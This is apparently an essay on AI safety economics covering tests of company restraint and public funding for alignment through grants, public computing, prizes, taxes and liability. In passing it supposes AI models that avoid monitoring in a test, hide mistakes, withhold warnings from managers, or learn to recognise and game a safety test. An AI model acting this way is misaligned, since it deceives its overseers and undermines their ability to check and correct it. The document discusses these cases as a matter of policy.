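The best evidence that an AI company can hold back when competitors do not would be for one to withhold a finished model, for a reason it had published in advance, while a competitor sold one just as good. Suppose Anthropic announced now that it wouldn't release any model that tried to avoid monitoring in a particular test. In the spring its new model fails the test, and OpenAI releases a comparable model the same week. Anthropic waits six months and loses a tenth of its sales, or about $3.4 billion at the rate of its third quarter in 2026. Outside evaluators confirm that the model passed the test before Anthropic released it. If Anthropic instead rewrote the test after the model had failed, competitive pressure would have overridden its commitment.

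If the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust blocked a release that Amodei wanted, and the founders accepted the decision, that would show that the trust has power in practice. The same would be true if the OpenAI committee that can halt releases stopped one that the company's leaders wanted, and they complied. A public record of these decisions would let outsiders tell whether a committee approves every release because the models are safe or because it would approve any model.

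Researchers could also look for the effect of competition across many releases. For each new model, they would need to know how long the company planned to test it, how long the testing actually lasted, and whether a competitor released a model during that time. If companies regularly cut their testing short in the weeks after a competitor's release, competition is weakening their safety work even if no one breaks a written promise. Evaluators inside the companies could collect those dates without revealing how the models work.

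## Proposals to pay for AI research that serves the public

AI companies that want to be more careful need better ways to test and control their models, but a company will usually pay for that research only if it expects to earn the money back. Governments, charities and economists have suggested several ways to fund the research that companies leave unfunded, from grants to taxes that make careless development more expensive.

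### Why useful research goes unfunded

Suppose a method for catching AI agents that hide their mistakes costs 10 to develop and would be worth 6 to each of five companies. A company that paid for it alone would lose 4, so none of them does, even though the method would be worth 30 to them together. They could split the cost and pay 2 each. But if four companies paid 2.5 each, the fifth would gain 6 and the others only 3.5, so each company would prefer to let the others pay.

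The five companies could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all of them pay. A company that refused would get nothing, so each would do better by signing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did something a little like this in 2023, when they set up a shared fund for safety research that began with about $10 million. But companies making such an agreement don't count the benefits to everyone else. If the method cost 40 and was also worth 100 to people outside the industry, the total benefit would be 130, but the five companies would still gain only 30 and wouldn't pay for it.

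The economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by American companies returned about 21% a year to the company that paid for it and about 55% to society. Their figures cover many industries and predate modern AI, so the gap between the two returns could be larger or smaller for AI safety research.

AI companies pay for safety research that improves their products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots much more useful. Companies have less reason to pay for research that might put customers off. Moon and Boudreaux observe that existing tests of AI systems cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not how a system changes who takes part in decisions. They want researchers to develop tests of this, and organisations to check whether they could hand decisions back to people.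 Such work might put customers off a developer's best-selling product by showing that it makes their staff unable to run their own company.

### Whether companies develop the wrong kind of AI

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies may also spend too much on replacing workers and too little on helping them. New technology has always taken over some tasks, but it has also created new ones that need people, and wages have kept up when the two were roughly in balance. They think the balance has tipped towards automation. They are most critical of "so-so" technologies, which replace workers but are barely cheaper or better than them. AI could instead help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, or let nurses do more diagnosis and treatment.

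One of their explanations is that a company can save more from automation than society does. Suppose a worker earns 20 and could earn only 15 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for 18. The company saves 2 but the worker loses 5, so together they are 3 worse off. Taxes can also encourage automation. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. Researchers also tend to follow the dominant approach, and large technology companies whose business is automation strongly influence which approach that is.

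Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, work out when a government should try to steer research. An innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more productive, if it is used in goods that take a lot of labour to produce, and if the workers it helps are poor. The case for steering is strongest when the losers are hard to compensate.

Suppose invention A would add 100 to owners' income and take 40 from workers, while invention B would add 15 for owners and 30 for workers. If taxes and benefits cost nothing to run, A is better, because the government can move 70 from owners to workers and leave each group 30 better off. If a third of the tax money is lost to avoidance and administration, getting 70 to workers costs owners 105, which leaves owners 5 worse off and makes B the better choice.

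Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering research becomes more valuable as technology lowers the value of labour, then less valuable once labour's value falls below a certain point. If machines can do almost everything, making work slightly more productive achieves little, and the government should instead redistribute income and direct research more towards people's well-being than their productivity. People who worry about losing influence might want to keep steering for longer, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on government payments lose the leverage that their work and taxes gave them.

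### Can governments choose a direction?

Many economists reply that governments can't reliably tell which inventions will help workers. In an earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) gave intelligent assistants as an example of labour-friendly innovation. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors later found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff at one software company resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the biggest gains for the least skilled. But customer support is also one of the industries where companies are replacing staff fastest, often with the same kind of model. A government that subsidised AI assistants in 2020 could therefore have funded both tools that help workers and tools that replace them.

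Governments have also backed the wrong technology. Between 1982 and 1992, Japan spent roughly $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, which built special computers for logical reasoning, but ordinary computers soon overtook them. But the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began supporting a small programme on neural networks in 2004, when they were unfashionable. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. These cases suggest that governments do better by funding many inexpensive projects than one expensive one, though two examples can't prove it.

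A government could also tax software and labour at similar rates. Companies would still decide what to develop, but they would no longer have a tax reason to prefer machines to workers. The objection about picking winners applies fully to subsidies for a named product but hardly at all to this kind of tax change. It is also weaker against funding research that nobody would sell, because companies have no projects there for the government to displace.

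### Public grants and who controls them

The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, is probably the largest government-led grant programme for AI alignment. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its total budget is £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. Governments, charities and AI companies all contribute, and expert reviewers and a moderation board choose the projects.

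One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, so it has less reason to deceive. Davidson's argument requires a system like this, because it relies on AI to warn owners and leaders truthfully. In another project, economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and a system's memory affect its behaviour.

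OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which raises the concern that AI companies could influence research meant to keep them in check. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI says its contribution won't affect which projects are chosen. The separate review board makes that plausible, but the people running a fund have some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass a donor if they hope for another donation, even if nobody asks them to. A compulsory levy on AI companies would weaken that incentive, because no company could stop paying when it disliked the results.

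Grants also depend on governments' plans, and researchers who need five years to test an idea can't rely on money that may disappear after an election. The UK AI Security Institute had said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of basic science, began ending large numbers of grants in April 2025 because the new administration considered them too focused on diversity. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) says that some of the cancelled projects were on detecting deepfakes.

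It is too early to know whether the Alignment Project's grants have made AI safer. The institute could learn much about this by comparing the 60 funded projects with the 41 shortlisted projects that did not receive funding. Sabrina Howell used a similar method to study grants to small American energy companies, comparing applicants ranked just above and just below the cut-off. She found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. Her result shows that public research money can start work that would not otherwise have happened, though attracting investors is easier than making a powerful AI system safe.

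Who benefits from the research also depends on who owns the results. Under American law, universities and small companies can usually patent what they invent with federal grants. The Alignment Project offers recipients private investment to turn their work into commercial products, so some of its results may not be free to use. That may be acceptable for a product that needs years of further work, but a patent on a basic safety test would recreate the problem the grant was meant to solve.

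Alignment grants mainly address the fear that everyone, including owners, will lose influence to automated systems. They do little for people who lose influence to a small group of other people, and could leave them worse off, because AI that reliably follows instructions gives more power to whoever instructs it. Grants could also address people's private choices, for example by paying for studies that follow chatbot users over several years.

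### Public computing

Many academic researchers can't afford the computers that AI experiments require. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects them with computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years.

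In September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, run by university supercomputing centres in San Diego and Austin. The centre's $35 million over five years pays for a website, training, support and coordination, not large purchases of processors. It is far less than the $2.6 billion over six years that a federal task force recommended in 2023. Much of the computing comes from other agencies and companies, which can decide how much to offer. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law.

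The evidence for NAIRR so far is mostly user counts and examples. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team that trained a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases on farms, using a dataset of more than 134 million images and captions. The model could help farmers, but it has little to do with who controls AI. Most of the time on a resource open to all of science will go to other subjects unless someone reserves a share for work on oversight.

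California's plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, would give the public a more direct say. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, describes a 14-member consortium that would design the service. Legislative leaders would appoint three members from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The state would own the service, and the consortium would recommend how to choose its users. But the plan takes effect only when the legislature funds it.

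California left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group already working with the responsible state agency then organised a consortium itself, with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Researchers from seven universities joined, and their report is due by 1 January 2027. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, told StateScoop that many people he spoke to felt helpless about AI and that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology". A month after the budget decision, California announced a contract to buy Anthropic's Claude for state agencies at half price.

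The same state agency recommended in November that CalCompute let independent researchers test advanced AI systems. It suggested funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees developers pay outside organisations to verify their safety. If developers paid $100 million a year in fees, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million. This would give CalCompute an income that doesn't depend on the yearly budget, but it would make verification more expensive. In Pinter's model, people gain when firms move a little money from AI capacity into verification. A charge on computing or on sales of AI services would avoid that problem.

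Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that a few colleges are building their own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT without waiting for the state, while continuing to use commercial services. Britain is also expanding access to computing with four new national centres, described in ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*.

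Public computing mostly addresses the loss of influence to a few companies, because it lets universities and charities study or build AI without those companies' permission. It helps less with testing the most advanced systems, because outsiders also need access to the models, which only the developers can give. A researcher with a thousand free processors still can't examine a model that OpenAI uses internally and hasn't released.

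### A CERN for AI

Some researchers and politicians want governments to jointly run a large AI laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. The World Wide Web began at CERN, which in 1993 let anyone use the Web's software for free.

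The European Future AI Initiative is the closest version of this idea so far. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out the computing. Its work will include models that predict how a physical scene will change and tools for scientific research. The founders want to fund work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for most investors.

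Most of the announced support comes from companies. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have promised €800 million over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the American chip maker AMD and the technology arm of Germany's Schwarz Group. Nobody has published how much each will contribute or how much will be cash. AMD would benefit if the laboratory's methods worked best on its chips, so the rules for choosing equipment and projects will affect whose interests the laboratory serves.

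The seven countries are also considering reserving 100 million hours a year on AI processors, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night. That would be a lot for a university, but xAI's Colossus data centre already had about 200,000 processors in 2025.

A public laboratory can also join the race to release advanced AI. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the initiative as an attempt to rely less on American and Chinese companies, which means developing advanced models in Europe. In the earlier game between two AI companies, each early release added ten percentage points to the risk of a disaster. A third laboratory that released early would add to that risk even if it were publicly owned. Public ownership would help only if the laboratory's managers were under less pressure to release early, but governments that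 have spent a billion euros to catch up will want results.

The sequencing of the human genome shows how a public project can be drawn into a race with a company, and how its open results can help other researchers. When Celera announced in 1998 that it would finish first, the public Human Genome Project brought its own deadline forward. But the public project put its data online within a day of producing them, while Celera charged for access. Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes in the public data and found that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Open results from an AI laboratory could therefore help many people outside it.

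Openness is riskier in AI than in genome sequencing or particle physics. A method that makes a model more reliable can also make a dangerous model more useful, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The European laboratory's founders say they want open science and new companies, but they haven't chosen licences for its results or models. The laboratory could publish safety tests and defences immediately and review powerful models before release. Independent scientists would need to join that review, or the laboratory could use safety as an excuse to keep commercially valuable work secret.

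In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more ambitious proposal, which would avoid the race by having one international laboratory develop the most advanced AI and banning similar work elsewhere. This would address the fear of losing control to machines more directly than any grant, because the laboratory could wait without losing ground to a competitor. But it would give enormous power to whoever governed the laboratory, and the United States and China would both have to give up their strongest companies' independence. The European version mainly shifts influence between countries, and from private companies to states, so ordinary citizens wouldn't necessarily notice a difference.

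CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to develop a particle physics model with Mistral AI, a private French company. Neither gave a budget or a timetable. CERN has the data but needs Mistral's experience of building large models, and a new public laboratory would probably also be short of people with that experience.

### Public budgets and private ones

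The budgets for these programmes are small, and the largest isn't mainly public money:

| Programme | Announced total | Average per year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | $7 million | Began in September |
| CalCompute | None | None | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | Varies by project | 60 projects chosen |
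| British national computing centres | £76 million | About £15 million | Opening in stages |
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion | About €200 million | Expected to start in spring 2027 |

Anthropic alone has about $70 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, nearly all for computing. The European laboratory's yearly budget is about a third of 1% of that. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue matches the funding for the Alignment Project's first round about every five hours. These comparisons are inexact because much of Anthropic's spending serves customers rather than research, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

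Governments spend heavily on AI when they expect it to speed up science. According to Skinner, the US Department of Energy announced 278 awards in 2026 worth up to $5 billion for national science challenges, and the NSF is spending $400 million over four years on automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. The Alignment Project's budget is less than 1% of the Energy Department's figure. Lack of money therefore doesn't explain why governments spend so little on keeping AI under human control.

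A small budget can pay for valuable research. A mathematician working on proofs about how AI systems learn needs a salary and a few colleagues, and a good proof would be useful even to the largest company. Experiments on the most advanced models cost more as the models grow, so public programmes could leave the training of large models to companies and fund independent tests and research on questions that companies would rather not ask.

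### Prizes and promises to buy

Governments pay grants before they know whether the research will succeed. With a prize, they pay only whoever reaches a goal. With an advance purchase commitment, they promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities. The promised price is high enough to make the investment worthwhile.

The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Companies sold them in rich countries but had little reason to build factories to supply countries that couldn't pay much. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. A company could sell to poor countries for up to $3.50 a dose, and the fund added another $3.50 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply part of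 it could receive the same share of the fund. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years could therefore earn an extra $225 million, but only if it delivered them.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three companies had developed suitable vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Vaccination also spread faster in poor countries than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such fund. But two of the vaccines were nearly finished when the commitment began, so the program is better evidence that such commitments can get factories built and products delivered than that they can lead to discoveries. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that much of the money went to large companies that were already selling the vaccine profitably elsewhere.

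Software costs almost nothing to copy, so developers don't need a reward for building factories. Paying them for each copy in use would mainly encourage adoption. For example, a government could pay developers for every hospital that used a tool to detect when an AI assistant had withheld a warning from the hospital's managers. A single large prize would be a better way to encourage developers to invent the tool.

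The US defence research agency DARPA ran a prize contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winners received $4 million, and the teams had to make their systems available to everyone. Attackers can use the same systems to find flaws, so the benefit depends on software maintainers running them first.

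DARPA could tell whether a system had worked because it knew where the flaws were. A prize for AI safety would need an equally clear definition of success, but any score is a proxy. If a prize went to the model that admitted the largest share of its mistakes in a test, teams would train models to pass the test, and some models might learn to recognise it. Hidden tests, long delays before payment and the right to take money back would reduce the problem. Because safety is hard to score, prizes suit narrow problems better than alignment as a whole.

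A prize can address any loss of agency that someone can measure. It could reward a chatbot that helps users keep to goals they wrote down months earlier, or software that lets a company's board check what an automated manager is doing. It is harder to imagine a contest that would stop power from moving to a few owners. Organisers choose the goal, so a contest funded by companies would probably avoid that subject.

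### Taxes and liability

Taxes and lawsuits can also change what companies research. Suppose a company's new model has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000 to outsiders, an average of 10. Safety research costing 4 would halve that chance and save outsiders an average of 5. The company won't pay for the research if outsiders bear the damage. If courts make the company pay for all the damage, spending 4 on the research saves it an average of 5.

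This stops working when the damage is more than the company can pay. If the company in the example were worth only 300, the research would save it an average of 1.5, and the company would go ahead without the research. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add damages in smaller cases when the same carelessness could have caused a disaster too large to compensate. Here the company couldn't pay 700 of the disaster's damage, which at a 1% chance is an average cost of 7. If the carelessness also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add 70 to the damages for that accident, and the company would again face the full average cost. Courts would have to estimate the chance of disasters that had never happened, and their estimates could be far off.

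Under this approach, companies pay for their own research and usually own the results. No official chooses the projects, which answers the objection about picking winners. In an encouraging example from pollution policy, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found that the European Union's carbon market raised patenting of low-carbon technology among the companies it covered by about 10%, without reducing their other patents. But lost influence is harder to define and measure than carbon emissions. A tax on something easier to measure, such as computing, would fall equally on companies using it to test safety and those using it to make apps more addictive.

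Liability can encourage useful inventions or discourage them. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that American states that limited doctors' and hospitals' liability had fewer medical device patents afterwards, presumably because there was less demand for devices that prevent mistakes. But in another study, they found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the suppliers of implant materials faced a sudden rise in lawsuits. The suppliers earned little from implants and could stop selling to implant makers. An AI law that made every supplier of data or open software liable for what a developer did with it could have a similar effect, so liability should probably fall on the companies that can make the system safer.

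Taxes and liability fit personal harm best, because a person who has been deceived or injured can show a court what happened. They can also affect the balance of power between workers and owners. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a tax on each automated job is the policy that fully removes excess automation. The tax would also give inventors less reason to develop machines that barely save money. But nobody can sue over a gradual loss of influence that thousands of companies caused together while lowering prices for customers.

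### Getting companies to use the results

A company may ignore good research even when it is free. Suppose a government pays for and publishes the method from the earlier example, which was worth 6 to each of five companies. If using it delays each new model and costs a company 7 in lost sales, none of them will use it. Each might use it if the others had to as well, because much of what a company loses by waiting goes to its competitors.

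A safety invention can be free to use and still take decades to be widely adopted, as happened with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about 14% of Americans were wearing them in 1983. States then began requiring drivers to wear them, and by 1987, nearly thirty years after Volvo introduced the belt, the figure was above 40%.

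Public bodies could use their purchasing power to speed up the adoption of AI research that serves the public. California could agree to buy Claude only if Anthropic let independent researchers run the best published tests on it and publish the results. Insurers could charge less to companies that pass those tests, and regulators could eventually require them. These conditions would cost the state less than building its own models, and competitors who wanted the same contracts would have to meet them too. However, the state would need staff who could tell when a company had found a way around the tests, and another supplier it could buy from.
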